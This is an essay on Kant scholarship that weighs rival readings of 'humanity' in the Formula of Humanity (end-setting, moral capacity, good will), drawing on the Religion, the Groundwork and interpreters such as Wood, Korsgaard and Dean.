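In a section on respect for others, Kant says that it is always contrary to duty to despise people, in the sense of denying them the respect we owe to human beings in general (6:462). He concedes that we sometimes cannot help inwardly looking down on someone, but says that showing it is an offence. He says he cannot deny even a vicious man the respect due to him as a human being, although the man's deeds make him unworthy of it (6:463). For this reason he rejects punishments that dishonour humanity itself, such as quartering a man, having dogs tear him apart, or cutting off his nose and ears. In the other half of the book, on law, he says that a criminal's innate personality protects him from being used merely as a means, even if a court has taken away his civil personality (6:331).

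In setting out the usual case for the end-setting reading, Kahn cites 6:463, where Kant tells us to respect humanity even in people who are unworthy of it. That much is right, and it counts against Dean. But Kant's reason there concerns the predisposition to good, not the setting of ends. He says blame must never turn into complete contempt, because that would suppose that the wrongdoer could never improve. This does not fit the idea of a human being, who as a moral being can never entirely lose the predisposition to good. Elsewhere he says that someone who acts against this predisposition may be contemptible, though the humanity in him is not (6:441).

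Kant considers what would happen to someone who lost moral feeling, the susceptibility to pleasure or displeasure at the thought that an action agrees or conflicts with duty (6:399). Nobody can have a duty to acquire moral feeling, because a person without it would not feel bound by any duty, including that one. Kant thinks that everybody has it from the start and has only to cultivate it. A man with no trace of it would be morally dead. In Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's translation, *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, his humanity would dissolve into mere animality, as if by chemical laws, and mix permanently with the mass of other natural beings (6:400).

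Kant does not say what would happen to this man's intelligence. Nothing in the passage suggests that he would forget how to count or stop making plans, and if he kept these abilities, his humanity cannot have consisted in them. He loses the ability to feel the claim of duty, which is different from a good will. Vicious people are not morally dead, and Kant explains on the same page that when we say a man has no conscience, we mean that he ignores his conscience.

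So the committed wrongdoer keeps his humanity, while the morally dead man has none, even if he has done far less harm. We would expect this if the moral-capacity reading were correct. But Kant's morally dead man is only hypothetical, because Kant holds that no human being is morally dead.

### Three predispositions

Kant comes closest to describing a reasoner outside morality in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793). The passage is in the book's first essay, which had appeared in a Berlin monthly in 1792. Kant wants to explain how human beings can be evil, and begins with what is good in their nature. He finds three original predispositions, meaning elements without which a human being would not be possible (6:26–28).

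The first is animality, which covers the drives to stay alive, to have children and care for them, and to live in company. It does not require reason. The second is humanity, which Kant uses here in an unflattering sense to mean a kind of self-love based on comparison. People judge whether they are happy by comparing themselves with others, which requires reason, and they want others to think well of them. At first they want only equality, with nobody above them. But they worry that others are trying to get ahead, so they come to want to get ahead themselves, and this leads to jealousy, rivalry, ingratitude and spite. Kant thinks nature meant this rivalry as a spur to culture.

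The third is personality, the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive by itself. People can misuse the first two predispositions and graft vices onto them, but they cannot graft anything evil onto personality. For Kant, animality needs no reason, and humanity rests on practical reason that only serves other incentives. Only personality rests on reason that is practical of itself and lays down laws unconditionally. People cannot destroy any of the three predispositions, so even the worst person still has personality in this sense.

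Kant's two uses of "humanity" make the term hard to interpret. The humanity of the *Groundwork* can hardly be the second predisposition alone, since it would be odd to command people to treat one another's competitive self-love as an end in itself. Kahn reports that Paul Guyer takes it to include both the second and the third predispositions, while John Rawls and Denis Savage identify it with the third only. Guyer objects that Rawls then struggles to explain why we must help other people with their ordinary projects, and has to bring in a notion of true human needs to do so. Kant slips into the wider sense a few lines later, where he calls the idea of the moral law, together with respect for it, personality itself, and explains this as the idea of humanity considered quite intellectually (6:28).

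### A reasoner that never suspects the moral law

In a footnote to his list, Kant explains why personality needs a place of its own (6:26). He says that, so far as we can see, the fact that a being has reason does not imply that this reason can determine the will unconditionally, merely by the thought that its principles are fit to be universal laws.

Kant writes that "the most rational mortal being in the world" might still need incentives from objects of desire to determine its choice. It might reason perfectly about how to get the greatest sum of what it wants without ever suspecting that there could be a moral law that commands absolutely. If the law were not given to us from within, he says, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it or win our will over to it.

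Kant's being is close to the version of the skilled reasoner, described earlier, that lacks any capacity for morality. The one difference is that the skilled reasoner may be able to say correctly what duty requires, whereas Kant's being has no idea that duty exists. Presumably one could teach it the vocabulary, and it could learn which acts people call wrong, as a person born deaf can learn which chords people call discords.

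The footnote is consistent with what Kant had written five years before. In 1788 he called our consciousness of the moral law a fact of reason, because we cannot derive it from anything prior, such as an awareness of freedom (5:31). We learn from the law that we are free. His example is a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person (5:30). The man may not dare to say whether he would refuse, but he will admit without hesitation that he could. He knows that he could because he knows that he ought to. The being in the footnote would never discover its freedom this way, and would only compare being hanged with whatever it stood to lose by lying.

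### The objection from Wood and Korsgaard

Kahn writes that the footnote has some notoriety. Critics have called it Kant's worst mistake, a needless concession to rival schools, and a rejection of his earlier ethics. Kahn takes the argument behind these charges mainly from a 1998 essay by Allen Wood, and finds similar reasoning in Christine Korsgaard's *Creating the Kingdom of Ends* (1996).

The argument starts from the assumption that humanity is the capacity to set ends and organise them. Anyone who does this has to compare ends and judge some to be worth more than others, which requires an awareness of standards of value. But if Kant is right, morality is the foundation of all such standards. A being that can set and organise ends can therefore recognise morality and respond to it, and so it has personality. On this view, the reasoner described in the footnote could not exist.

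The step from comparing things by a standard to being aware of morality looks weak. A merchant can rank investments by profit, and a chess player can rank moves by her chances of winning, without any view about what makes those standards good. Even if morality is the foundation of all value, it does not follow that everyone who compares things by some standard is aware of that foundation. Kant allowed in 1788 that reason can weigh well-being and woe separately from good and evil.

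The critics have a better argument from freedom. A being that sets its own ends, instead of following its strongest desire, is free in the negative sense that its inclinations do not determine what it does. Kant argues in the *Groundwork* that such a being must also stand under the moral law. If the footnote describes a being that sets ends but is not under the moral law, Kant has taken back one of the main arguments of his ethics, and Wood and Korsgaard would rather give up the footnote than that argument.

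### Kahn's answer

Kahn accepts the argument from freedom but denies that it applies to the *Religion*. He points out that the definition of humanity as the power to set ends comes from several of Kant's other works, not from the *Religion*, where the predisposition to humanity rests on reason that only serves other incentives. Kahn concludes that "humanity" in this book means purely instrumental reason. A being that had only instrumental reason would find means to the ends its desires supplied, but would not choose any of those ends itself. It would not be free even in the negative sense, and strictly speaking it would have no will.

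In support, Kahn notes that Kant treats "humanity" and "personality" as interchangeable in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:87) and the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:422–423), but insists in the *Religion* that personality does not follow from humanity. Kant published the *Religion* between those two works, so he more likely used the words differently there than changed his mind twice.

The wording of the footnote also favours Kahn on the main point. Kant denies that moral capacity follows from having *reason*, but he does not deny that it follows from being free, and in 1788 he had reaffirmed that freedom and the moral law imply each other (5:29). The student notes of 1784 contain the same contrast between reason and freedom, so the critics are probably wrong to think that Kant retreated from his earlier position.

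"Purely instrumental" may, however, understate what the being in the footnote can do. Besides finding means, it adds up its incentives and works out what would best satisfy them overall, which is a large part of what the end-setting reading means by organising ends. It can put off a pleasure, drop a project that demands too much, and adopt a new one because it fits well with the rest. Most people who watched it would say that it sets ends. Whether it does so in Kant's sense depends on whether it could step back from all its incentives together, and Kahn's position requires that it could not.

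Kahn's reading of the footnote's lesson is more doubtful. He thinks Kant is reminding us how little we can know. Each of us would be irrational not to believe that he is free, but it remains logically possible that we are not, and that what we take for setting ends is only a mechanical process. Perhaps, Kahn says, you and I are such beings. Kant's general theory of knowledge does allow for this. But in the second half of the footnote, Kant says that the law is given to us from within and that through it we become aware of our freedom and accountability. He is contrasting us with the merely prudent reasoner rather than asking whether we might be one.

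### Whether such a being is possible

Kahn attributes to Wood and Korsgaard the view that a being that really sets ends must have the capacity for morality, even if it never uses it. On this view, the skilled reasoner, like the committed wrongdoer, could act from duty but does not. It would have full standing on both the end-setting and the moral-capacity readings, and would lack it only on the good-will reading.

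If Kahn is right, a reasoner with no capacity for morality is conceivable, but it does not set ends, even if it seems to. None of the three readings gives such a reasoner full standing. Kahn leaves open whether purely instrumental reason is possible, a question he calls contentious. Some philosophers hold that a being able to follow even the rule "take the necessary means" must already respond to reasons that do not depend on desire.

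One can also read the footnote literally, so that the being sets ends in the ordinary sense and is not under moral law. This fits 6:434, where Kant grants a human being the ability to set ends simply as part of nature and gives it a price. The readings then disagree about the being's standing, because the end-setting reading would have to grant it full standing even though Kant describes it as a stranger to the moral law. A defender could accept that result but would find little support for it in these works, since Kant says at 5:87 that creatures are ends in themselves only through personality.

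The difference between an unused capacity and a missing one also affects how Kant would judge the being. Another note in the *Religion* expresses this algebraically, with moral goodness as *a* (6:22). If the moral law were no incentive for us, its absence from our motives would be a mere lack, with the value 0. But the law is an incentive for us, so when we fail to act on it, something in us must be working against it, and the value is −*a*. Kant therefore says that a human being who always keeps the law for the sake of something else is evil, despite his good deeds (6:30–31). A reasoner for whom the law was no incentive would be neither good nor evil. The two might do the same things all their lives, and Kant warns that we cannot observe the principles on which people act, sometimes not even our own (6:20).

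## 1876 to 1999: early good-will readings and the rise of the end-setting reading

Others identified humanity with a good will before Dean did. Lara Denis (2010) argues against his interpretation in *Humanity, Obligation, and the Good Will* and points to F. H. Bradley, H. J. Paton and W. D. Ross as earlier writers to compare. Paton's version is the most developed, but he drew a conclusion from it that Dean could not accept.

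### Bradley, Paton and Ross

Bradley, a British idealist, discusses the idea of duty for duty's sake in a chapter of *Ethical Studies* (1876). He begins with Kant's claim that only a good will is good without qualification. On the view he sets out, it follows that the end of morality is the good will itself, and that I am an absolute end insofar as I am a good will. This equates being an end in itself with having a good will. But Bradley means a good will that I am supposed to realise in myself, whereas Kant says that the end in itself is not something to be produced (4:437). Bradley also presents this view mainly to criticise it, objecting that a will that aims only at being good has nothing in particular to do.

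Paton, in *The Categorical Imperative* (1947), comments on the *Groundwork* almost line by line. In discussing the end in itself, he asks why Kant didn't simply say that this end is moral action done for the sake of duty. He answers that even morally good actions, unlike a good will, are not the supreme condition of all good. He adds that an end in itself must already exist, because nothing that our will merely produces can have absolute value. Paton thinks readers of Kant's opening pages already know that this end must be a good will (p. 169).

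Up to this point Paton sounds like Dean, but he immediately adds that Kant takes this "good or rational will" to be present in every rational agent, however much irrationality may overlay it. Even a degraded man is capable of moral action, has "an infinite potential value" and is still entitled to respect. Paton calls this a fundamental conviction of Kant's and sees Kant as the champion of the common man.

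Paton therefore gives the committed wrongdoer the full standing that the good-will reading denies. He can do so because he uses "good will" for something everyone has. Kant occasionally does the same. Denis notes Kant says in the *Religion* that the human being always has a good will (6:44), and she suggests that he means the predisposition to morality or a pure will. Lewis White Beck, whom Denis also cites, thought that a good will should be a *Wille* and a bad will a *Willkür*. *Wille* is Kant's term for the reason that gives the law, and *Willkür* is his term for the power of choice that obeys or breaks it. A wrongdoer's reason still gives the law, so in Beck's sense he has a good will. According to Wolemonwu's (2019) review of Dean's book, Dean rejects the notion of a good will found in Paton and Beck.

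Paton's phrase "potential value" shows the weak point in his position. If the degraded man really has a good will, its value should be actual. If his good will is only potential, then he has a capacity for a good will, and Paton's view is the moral-capacity reading in older vocabulary. The second interpretation better fits Paton's remark that "humanity" ought, strictly speaking, to be "personality" or "rational will".

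Ross discussed the *Groundwork* in *Kant's Ethical Theory* (1954). Denis cites him only in a "see also" reference to pages 12 and 52. This is enough to associate him with Paton, but not to show that he denied that people without a good will are ends in themselves.

### Rawls's plans and Hill's list

Interest in Kant's ethics grew quickly in the last decades of the twentieth century. The *Review of Kant's Ethical Thought by Allen Wood* (2001) credits a revival to John Rawls, Thomas Hill, Onora O'Neill, Barbara Herman and Korsgaard, among others. In *Kant's Menschheit and Its Interpretations* (2021), Chaly calls the view of humanity that now prevails in English-language scholarship "post-Rawlsian". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had described a person as a human life lived according to a plan that the person draws up by principles of rational choice. From there it was easy to think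 that Kant wants us to respect the power to make and follow such plans.

Hill's article "Humanity as an End in Itself" (1980) was the starting point for the discussion. Hill collected what Kant says about humanity in different works and concluded that it is a set of characteristics of persons, not the class of human beings. On his account, these include the capacities to act for reasons, to follow principles of prudence and efficiency, and to recognise unconditional moral requirements. They also include the power to set any end, which involves foreseeing consequences, adopting long-range goals and resisting temptation. By implication, they include some ability to understand the world and reason abstractly.

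As Chaly quotes him, Hill says that the distinguishing feature of humanity is "the power to set ends", and that we must respect it even in people who make themselves unworthy of it. Later defenders of the end-setting reading could build on that. But Hill's own list includes the capacity for morality, which is why Fasoro counts him with the moral-capacity reading. The list also leaves unclear the status of a being that has most of the items but lacks one. Hill hardly needed to settle this for human adults, since Kant thinks they have all of them.

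### Korsgaard's regress argument

In *Kant's Formula of Humanity* (1986, reprinted in 1996 in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends*), Korsgaard takes humanity to be wider than personality. In a passage that Chaly quotes, she says Kant means "a more general capacity for choosing, desiring, or valuing ends". She then tries to show that anyone who has any end must treat this capacity as an end in itself.

Suppose a retired bus driver gives up her evenings to learn the piano. She thinks playing is worth the trouble, not just something she craves. Korsgaard holds that everyone who acts for reasons similarly takes their ends to be good, in a sense that other people could in principle accept.

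The driver can now ask what makes playing the piano good. It can hardly be the instrument alone, since a piano would be only furniture if nobody cared about music. The value of playing seems to depend on her wanting to play, but wanting something does not make it good. People have cravings they would rather not have, and Kant says that every rational being must wish to be free of inclinations altogether (4:428). Perhaps playing is good because it will make her happy. But the value of happiness also depends on a further condition, since Kant denies on the first page of the *Groundwork* that happiness is good in a person whose will is bad.

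Korsgaard thinks that if the driver's end really is good, this search must stop at something that depends on no further condition, namely her rational choice of that end. On this account, rational choice confers value on its objects, and the driver must see herself as able to confer value through her rational choices.

The conclusion about dignity needs one more step. In *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Ridge quotes it from Korsgaard: to be the unconditioned condition of all other goods, rational nature "must itself be something of unconditional value", or in Kantian terms, an end in itself.

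Finally, she extends the result to everyone. The driver's choices confer value because she can choose rationally, not because she is herself. Her neighbour, who is learning the trumpet, can choose rationally too. As De Maagt explains, the idea is that if agency is enough to give my own humanity value, I am committed to saying the same of other agents. So the driver cannot consistently treat her piano practice as worthwhile and her neighbour's trumpet practice as worthless.

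The skilled reasoner from the first section might try to block the argument at the start by saying that it is going to learn the piano and that daily scales are the best means, without claiming that playing is good in any sense that others should accept. Korsgaard would answer that choosing for a reason already involves such a claim, and that a being that never made one would not be setting ends in her sense. This answer is reasonable, but it makes setting ends much more demanding than having goals and pursuing them cleverly.

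### From conferring value to having it

Critics most often attack the step from "my choice makes this good" to "my power of choice has unconditional value". Bachour (2014), in *Kantian Ethics and the Formula of Humanity*, lists the charge of a faulty inference among five objections to Kant's formula. The objection is that something can confer a property without having that property itself. A referee's decision makes a shot count as a goal, but it doesn't follow that the referee has scored. The driver's playing can also be good only if she has a pulse, but that doesn't make her pulse an end in itself.

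Korsgaard's defenders can reply that choosing, unlike having a pulse, is more than a background condition. When the driver takes her choice to settle that playing is worth her evenings, she treats her choosing as having authority. The objection's comparison with a referee supports this reply. A player who relies on the referee's decisions for her own goals but ignores them when the other side scores is inconsistent, even though the referee never touches the ball. Someone who relies on her own power of choice to make her ends good, but overrides the same power in others whenever it suits her, is inconsistent in the same way, because she gives that power authority and withdraws it at will.

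The reply seems to me to succeed in part. It shows that the power of choice has a kind of standing, though this is not quite what the 1986 essay claimed. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard recalls that she was then inclined to think the argument gave humanity something like intrinsic value, but later decided that on Kant's view all value must be conferred. On the later view, we give our humanity value by acting as we do, rather than discovering that it was valuable all along. This makes it harder to extend the argument to other people, since the driver might confer value on her own humanity and nobody else's. Even intrinsic value might not solve this problem. Langton (2007) argues that something can be intrinsically valuable and yet only subjectively so, and the neighbour could then still ask what the driver's valuing of herself has to do with him.

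The reply also depends on the claim that choosing things makes them good, rather than discovering that they already are. If the referee only reports that the ball crossed the line, he has only the authority of a good witness. A realist about value would say that playing Bach is worth doing because the music is beautiful, and that the driver chose well because she noticed this. The regress would then stop at the music. *The Value of Humanity* points out that Korsgaard's argument relies heavily on her separate arguments against realism. Anyone who rejects those has little reason to accept the step about dignity.

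Korsgaard's regress argument may not be Kant's, even if it is sound. In *Value without regress*, Timmermann (2006) denies that 4:428 contains a regress. He thinks Kant simply surveys the candidates for an objective end, and rightly does not hold that persons are special because they confer value on what they choose. He also objects that Korsgaard blurs Kant's distinction between moral and nonmoral goodness. The goodness of piano playing and that of a good will may not belong to a single chain.

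Kant's lectures of 1784 contain a regress, and they support Korsgaard's claim that an end in itself completes a series. They don't support her explanation of how it does so, since Kant never says in them that the moon or a mason's work becomes good because a free being has chosen it.

### Humanity completed in the good will

So far, Korsgaard seems to have given unconditional value to something other than a good will, which would contradict Kant's opening claim. She avoids this by treating the two as stages of one thing. Humanity, the power of rational choice, is complete only when reason fully determines our choices, which for Kant means that we choose morally. A good will is therefore completed humanity. Everyone who can choose rationally has humanity, much as a beginner already has some of the skill that a concert pianist has perfected. Respecting humanity in anyone therefore means respecting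 the power that a good will perfects.

This is an attractive way to join the two claims, but it is hard to maintain consistently. Suppose a burglar practices lock-picking as patiently as the driver practices her scales. Korsgaard does not want to say that his choice makes burglary good, so she has to say that only fully rational choices confer value and that his is not fully rational. In one place she writes that only our ability to choose rationally has unconditional value, and adds in parentheses that this holds when we choose "in a fully rational way", as someone with a good will does.

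Glasgow thinks this parenthesis, taken literally, commits Korsgaard to the good-will reading, although in many other places she insists that humanity and the good will are different. It would mean that the power of choice has unconditional value only in people who use it well. The burglar would then have humanity without the worth that is supposed to come with it.

She could answer that a power can keep its authority even when someone misuses it. If a parliament passes an unconstitutional law, the law is void, but the parliament can still legislate. Likewise, the burglar's choice doesn't make burglary good, but he keeps his standing. This answer is better than the parenthesis, but it leaves open why his power of choice has authority in the first place. His ability to pick suitable means to his ends can't explain it, since on Korsgaard's own account this ability is not enough to make the ends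 good. The obvious explanation is that he could choose in a fully rational way, and for Kant this is the capacity to act morally. So the regress argument, once it accounts for bad choices, seems to lead to either the good-will or the moral-capacity reading. It supports the end-setting reading only if every being that can set ends can also choose morally, as Korsgaard believes.

### Wood's case for humanity over personality

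Allen Wood made the fullest case that Kant meant what he said when he wrote "humanity". His essay *Humanity as End in Itself* appeared in the proceedings of a Kant congress in 1995 and in a collection in 1998, and he developed its position in *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999). According to the 2001 review, Korsgaard's influence on the book is especially strong, but Wood goes further than other interpreters in making the end in itself central to Kant's ethics.

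Wood starts from the three predispositions in the *Religion*. As Dean (2021) reports in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, Wood defines humanity as the capacity to set ends according to reason, and personality as the capacity to give oneself moral laws and obey them. Paton thought Kant should have written "personality" in the formula. Wood thinks "humanity" was the right word, because we have to respect rational nature in all its uses, not just its moral ones.

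The duty to help others illustrates what he means. Kant says that if someone is an end in itself, I must make her ends mine as far as I can (4:430). The driver's wish to play the piano is not a moral project. If only her moral capacity mattered, one might think we owed her help in becoming a better person but none in finding a teacher. Kant says nearly the opposite in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where the end I have a duty to adopt is other people's happiness, not their perfection (6:385–386). If humanity were a purely moral capacity, it would also be hard to see why Kant treats neglecting one's talents as a failure toward humanity (4:430). Paton himself, in discussing that example, allows "humanity" to cover all the rational powers people show in art and science.

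These are good reasons to think that respect for persons extends to their ordinary ends, but they do not show that the power to set ordinary ends is what makes someone a person. An ambassador's immunity covers her luggage, but the luggage is not why she has immunity. Similarly, the driver might have dignity because she can act morally, and we might owe her help with the piano because an end in itself is a whole human being with projects of her own. Wood's argument also needs the claim that her standing is grounded in her ability to set ends, and *The Metaphysics of Morals* counts against this claim by giving that ability only a price (6:434).

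Wood can make another point that does concern the ground. Kant introduces the end in itself as the possible source of a categorical imperative. If being an end in itself consists in being able to obey that imperative, the explanation looks circular, whereas the power to set ends can be described without mentioning morality. Paton answers this kind of worry by saying that rational agents are the ground of the imperative because it originates in their own will. On his account, the agent and the law explain each other. Whether that circle is vicious depends on whether Kant is trying to persuade someone who doesn't yet accept any moral law. In the second section of the *Groundwork* he isn't, since he is still working out what the law would be if there were one.

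For human beings, the choice between humanity and personality matters less than it seems to. Wood denies that a being could set ends without having the capacity for morality, so he grants standing to the same agents as someone who bases it on moral capacity. His later *Kantian Ethics* (2008), as Chaly quotes it, includes both capacities by defining persons as beings capable of instrumental, prudential "and above all of moral reason". Chaly uses this sentence to distinguish Wood from Korsgaard, although Fasoro assigns both to the same reading.

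### What drew readers to the view

By the end of the century, some version of this view was standard. Writing for an encyclopedia, Guyer (1998) says in *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics* that for Kant the ultimate source of value is human freedom, and that in the ideal community people freely pursue the ends they freely choose, as far as everyone else can do the same.

The end-setting reading appealed partly because it made Kant less forbidding. Among the critics Bachour cites, Iris Murdoch likened the Kantian hero to Milton's Lucifer, and Richard Taylor wrote that he would distrust a sincere follower of Kant's ethics as much as someone who drowned children for fun. Respecting a woman's decision to take up the piano sounds much less severe than judging whether she helped her friends out of duty. The reading is also easier to apply, since we can often see what people have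 chosen, while Kant thinks we cannot be sure of their motives.

Equal respect mattered more to the rise of the end-setting reading. People can gain and lose a good will, and some never acquire one, but nearly every adult can set ends, including people whose ends we dislike. In *Respect for Humanity*, a pair of lectures at Stanford, Hill (1994) defended a basic respect that people do not have to earn. Dean himself grants that the idea of all wills being ends in themselves, and not just good ones, is plausible enough on its own, and denies only that it is Kant's.

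Equal respect is a reason to prefer any widely shared capacity to a good will, but it does not favour setting ends over the capacity for morality, since Kant thinks that even the worst human being has the capacity for morality. Making plans may be the less equal basis, because people differ so much in how well they do it. Chaly complains that the prevailing view has trouble with people who live by tradition, prefer spontaneity to planning, or cannot set ends at all.

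Dean's doctoral dissertation, *What We Should Treat as an End in Itself*, dates from the same year as Wood's book. Dean agreed that scholars were right to attack the picture of Kant as a stuffy moralist with unrealistic demands. But he thought they went too far when they took the humanity in Kant's formula to be something every minimally rational person already has.

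## 1996 to 2013: the argument that humanity is a good will

Dean first argued in a 1996 article that humanity is a good will, and he developed the argument fully in *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory* (2006). He thinks the two are the same thing, and that Kant was making the same claim twice in different words. Other interpreters had tried to explain how humanity and the good will are related.

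### A commitment that allows lapses

In *What We Should Treat as an End in Itself*, Dean defines a good will as a commitment to do what duty requires, however much one must sacrifice. He adds that good wills, properly understood, are not so rare among people. According to Frierson, Dean expects people with a good will to be far from morally flawless.

The idea has a basis in the *Religion*, where Kant says that both the moral law and self-love move everybody, and that a person is good or evil according to which of them she makes the condition of the other (6:36). Suppose a bookkeeper has resolved never to falsify accounts. In a bad year, afraid for her job, she moves an invoice from December to January. A week later she is ashamed and tells her employer. She did wrong, but she still ranks morality above self-love. Her colleague keeps honest books unless a great deal of money is at stake.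 He ranks self-love first, so he lacks a good will even if he never handles such a sum.

Kant may have been stricter than this. He calls a human being evil who knows the moral law but has made occasional departures from it part of his policy (6:32), and he thinks this describes the whole species. It fits the colleague well. It does not fit the bookkeeper if she lapsed from weakness, but Kant counts such weakness as a grade of the propensity to evil too (6:29), and he says that becoming good takes a revolution in one's way of thinking (6:47). So he allows for good wills but does not suggest they are common. On Dean's reading, only human beings with a good will are ends in themselves, so if good wills are rare, few people are ends in themselves.

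A person with a good will can have ordinary projects as well as moral ones. Frierson notes that Dean finds value in all the end-setting of a properly ordered will, so if a bookkeeper has a good will, her wish to grow dahlias has value, as her honesty does. Wood's point that we owe people help with their ordinary ends is therefore no objection to Dean, at least when those people have a good will.

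### The identity argument

Dean's main argument is that being an end in itself is the same as being good without qualification. In his 2008 reply to Glasgow, he restates the argument roughly as follows.

1. An end in itself has absolute value, which means that it has value for every agent, whatever that agent's inclinations (4:428).
2. People seek different things only because their inclinations differ. If we leave inclinations out, reason tells everyone to preserve, cultivate and respect the same thing.
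3. An end in itself therefore has value in all possible circumstances.
4. To have value in all possible circumstances is to be good without qualification (4:393–394). So every end in itself is good without qualification.
5. Conversely, suppose that something is good without qualification. Its value cannot depend on inclinations, because there could be circumstances in which nobody had the inclinations it depended on.
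6. It therefore has value for every agent regardless of inclination, and so it is an end in itself.
7. Only a good will is good without qualification, and only humanity is an end in itself.
8. So humanity is a good will.

The converse argument in steps 5 and 6 shows only that a good will is an end in itself, which hardly anyone in this dispute would deny. If the argument excludes the committed wrongdoer, it does so because of the claim that every end in itself must also be good without qualification.

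The argument is weakest where it moves from "whatever anyone wants" to "in all possible circumstances". Kant counts calm reflection as a limited good because it makes a scoundrel worse, not because some people have no desire for it. Something can give everyone a reason to respect it, whatever they want, and still be bad when the wrong person has it. For example, a defendant has the right to address the court, and everyone present must let him speak, whatever they want. That right holds without exception, even when he is a gifted liar and his speaking is bad because his eloquence harms the victims.

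Dean could answer that for something always to have value is just for reason to require everyone always to respect it, so there is no further kind of goodness for it to lack. But this answer depends on a general theory of value, which the argument does not supply.

Dean also takes Kant's opening sentence as given and interprets "humanity" to fit it. Wood, in *The Good Will*, thinks it is increasingly hard to maintain that the sentence has a fundamental place in Kantian ethics. Even if Wood is right, Kant wrote the sentence, and a reader who gives it less importance still has to explain how it is consistent with what Kant says about humanity.

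### Permissible ends

Besides arguing from consistency, Dean claims that his reading better explains why our duty to help others covers only their permissible ends, why anyone should resolve to act morally, and how the different formulas of the categorical imperative are connected. In *Humanity, Obligation, and the Good Will*, Denis finds these arguments less plausible than the one from consistency.

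Kant says that the duty to make other people's ends one's own does not extend to immoral ends (6:450). Suppose a man asks his brother to help him move a sofa, and also to help him hide his savings from the wife he is divorcing. The man set both ends with the same power of choice. If ends have a claim on other people because they were set by that power, then hiding the savings seems to have some claim too. In a passage that Frierson quotes, Dean complains that on this view even a harmful choice has some weight, and other people's freedom merely outweighs it. Dean finds it more satisfying to say that such a choice has no weight. He admits that this is an intuition, though he thinks Kant shares it.

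Most people probably think that the brother should give no weight to the request to hide the money, but it doesn't follow that only the ends of good people have a claim on us. Frierson points out that Dean's good wills are not flawless, so they too will sometimes set impermissible ends. When the bookkeeper moved her invoice, she might have asked a friend to backdate a letter. Dean would say that we should respect her will but not help with the letter. This requires a distinction between respecting a will and respecting each of its ends, and defenders of the end-setting reading can use the same distinction.

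A person without a good will can also have permissible ends. The man who wants to cheat his wife still needs his sofa moved, and there is nothing wrong with wanting it moved. On Dean's reading, nothing about the man himself gives his brother a reason to help, so Dean has to find the reason elsewhere.

### Why be moral?

In *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*, Dean adapts Korsgaard's regress argument so that it ends in a good will. His example is a trip to Egypt. The trip has value for the traveler only if she wants to go, if going fits with the rest of what she wants, and if she can get there without acting immorally. Dean concludes that her choice gives the trip value only if it comes from a will that accepts principles of both prudence and morality.

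It would then be incoherent for her to give up that will for the sake of the trip, say by smuggling drugs to pay the fare, because the trip is worth taking only as the end of a properly ordered will. This gives Dean an answer to anyone who asks why they should be moral. People usually act immorally to get something they want, and on his account they thereby undermine whatever made it worth getting. The most common way to violate the humanity in one's own person is therefore to abandon one's commitment to morality. Other ways are suicide and permanently damaging one's mind.

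The traveller must also respect other people's wills. Dean does not think that Kant can show this from morally neutral premises, or that he is trying to, because the first two sections of the *Groundwork* ask only what morality would have to be like if there is such a thing. A rule that told each person to protect her own rational will and let her use up everyone else's would give each person something different to protect and set people irreconcilably against one another. Morality requires an end that everyone can share, so if there is any morality at all, it must protect every rational will. This argument avoids Korsgaard's difficulty in getting from the value of one's own humanity to the value of other people's, but it will persuade only people who already believe in morality.

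Dean's version has its own difficulty. If the dishonest colleague also goes to Egypt, pays with his own savings and behaves well there, his trip is prudent and permissible, and it seems to be worth as much as the bookkeeper's would be. A trip has value only if a good will *could* choose it, but it doesn't follow that a good will must have chosen it. Dean comes close to granting this in his reply to Glasgow, where he says that calling something valuable means calling it the object of a real or hypothetical agent's choice. If a hypothetical agent's choice is enough, the regress ends in a standard for choosing well rather than in a good will that anybody actually has.

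### How the formulas connect

Kant claims that his formulas of the categorical imperative express a single law (4:436), but it is not easy to see how. The Formula of Universal Law tells us to act only on principles that we could also will to be laws for everyone. The Formula of Humanity tells us to treat humanity as an end, without mentioning universal laws. On the good-will reading, the connection is straightforward. A good will is committed to acting only on principles fit to be universal laws, so the Formula of Humanity tells us to treat as an end the kind of will that follows the Formula of Universal Law.

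Dean finds a further connection in the feeling of respect (*Achtung*). People feel it for the moral law, but Kant also says that it always goes to persons and never to things (5:76). He describes a humble, ordinary man whose uprightness makes Kant's spirit bow, whether he likes it or not. Dean infers that we respect such a man for his commitment to the law, and that respect for persons and respect for the law are the same feeling. On this reading, an end in itself arouses the same feeling as the law because a good will shows that the law can prevail over desire.

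This describes well what people feel toward someone they admire, but it is less convincing as an account of the respect we owe to everyone. Kant says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that the respect we must show others is a maxim of limiting our self-esteem by the dignity of humanity in another person, not the feeling that comes from comparing our own worth with theirs, such as a pupil has for a teacher (6:449). Someone whose spirit bows before an upright man is making that kind of comparison. Nobody's spirit bows before the dishonest colleague, but it does not follow that we may treat him arrogantly.

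Bader connects the formulas differently. He argues that the Formula of Universal Law is incomplete until we know whose agreement is relevant when we ask whether a principle could be a law for everyone, and that the Formula of Humanity tells us. This connects the two at least as closely as Dean does. It also fits Kant's example of the false promise, in which he asks what would happen if everybody in need made such promises, not just people with good characters.

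### Goodness and moral status

Glasgow's "Kant's Conception of Humanity" (2007) is mainly a reply to Dean. As Dean summarises it, Glasgow agrees that anything good without qualification must be an end in itself, but denies that an end in itself must be good. On his account, goodness is only one kind of value, and calling something good means that we want to preserve, promote or otherwise bring it about. Humanity has another kind of value, which he calls moral status. It already exists, and it requires our acknowledgement.

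If Glasgow is right, something can have value for every agent without being good at all, so Dean's argument fails because he cannot infer that something is good without qualification from its having value for every agent.

Dean accepts part of this. He says in *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself* that rational nature is not primarily something to bring about, and that nobody has a duty to have as many children as possible to increase the number of rational beings. But he denies that Kant recognised two kinds of value here, and gives two main arguments.

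English translators of the *Groundwork* render *Wert* sometimes as "value" and sometimes as "worth", but Kant uses the same word for what a good will has in the book's opening paragraphs and for what an end in itself has at 4:428. He describes it as unconditional in both places. Glasgow concedes that Kant does not clearly and explicitly distinguish goodness from moral status, and Dean calls this concession an understatement.

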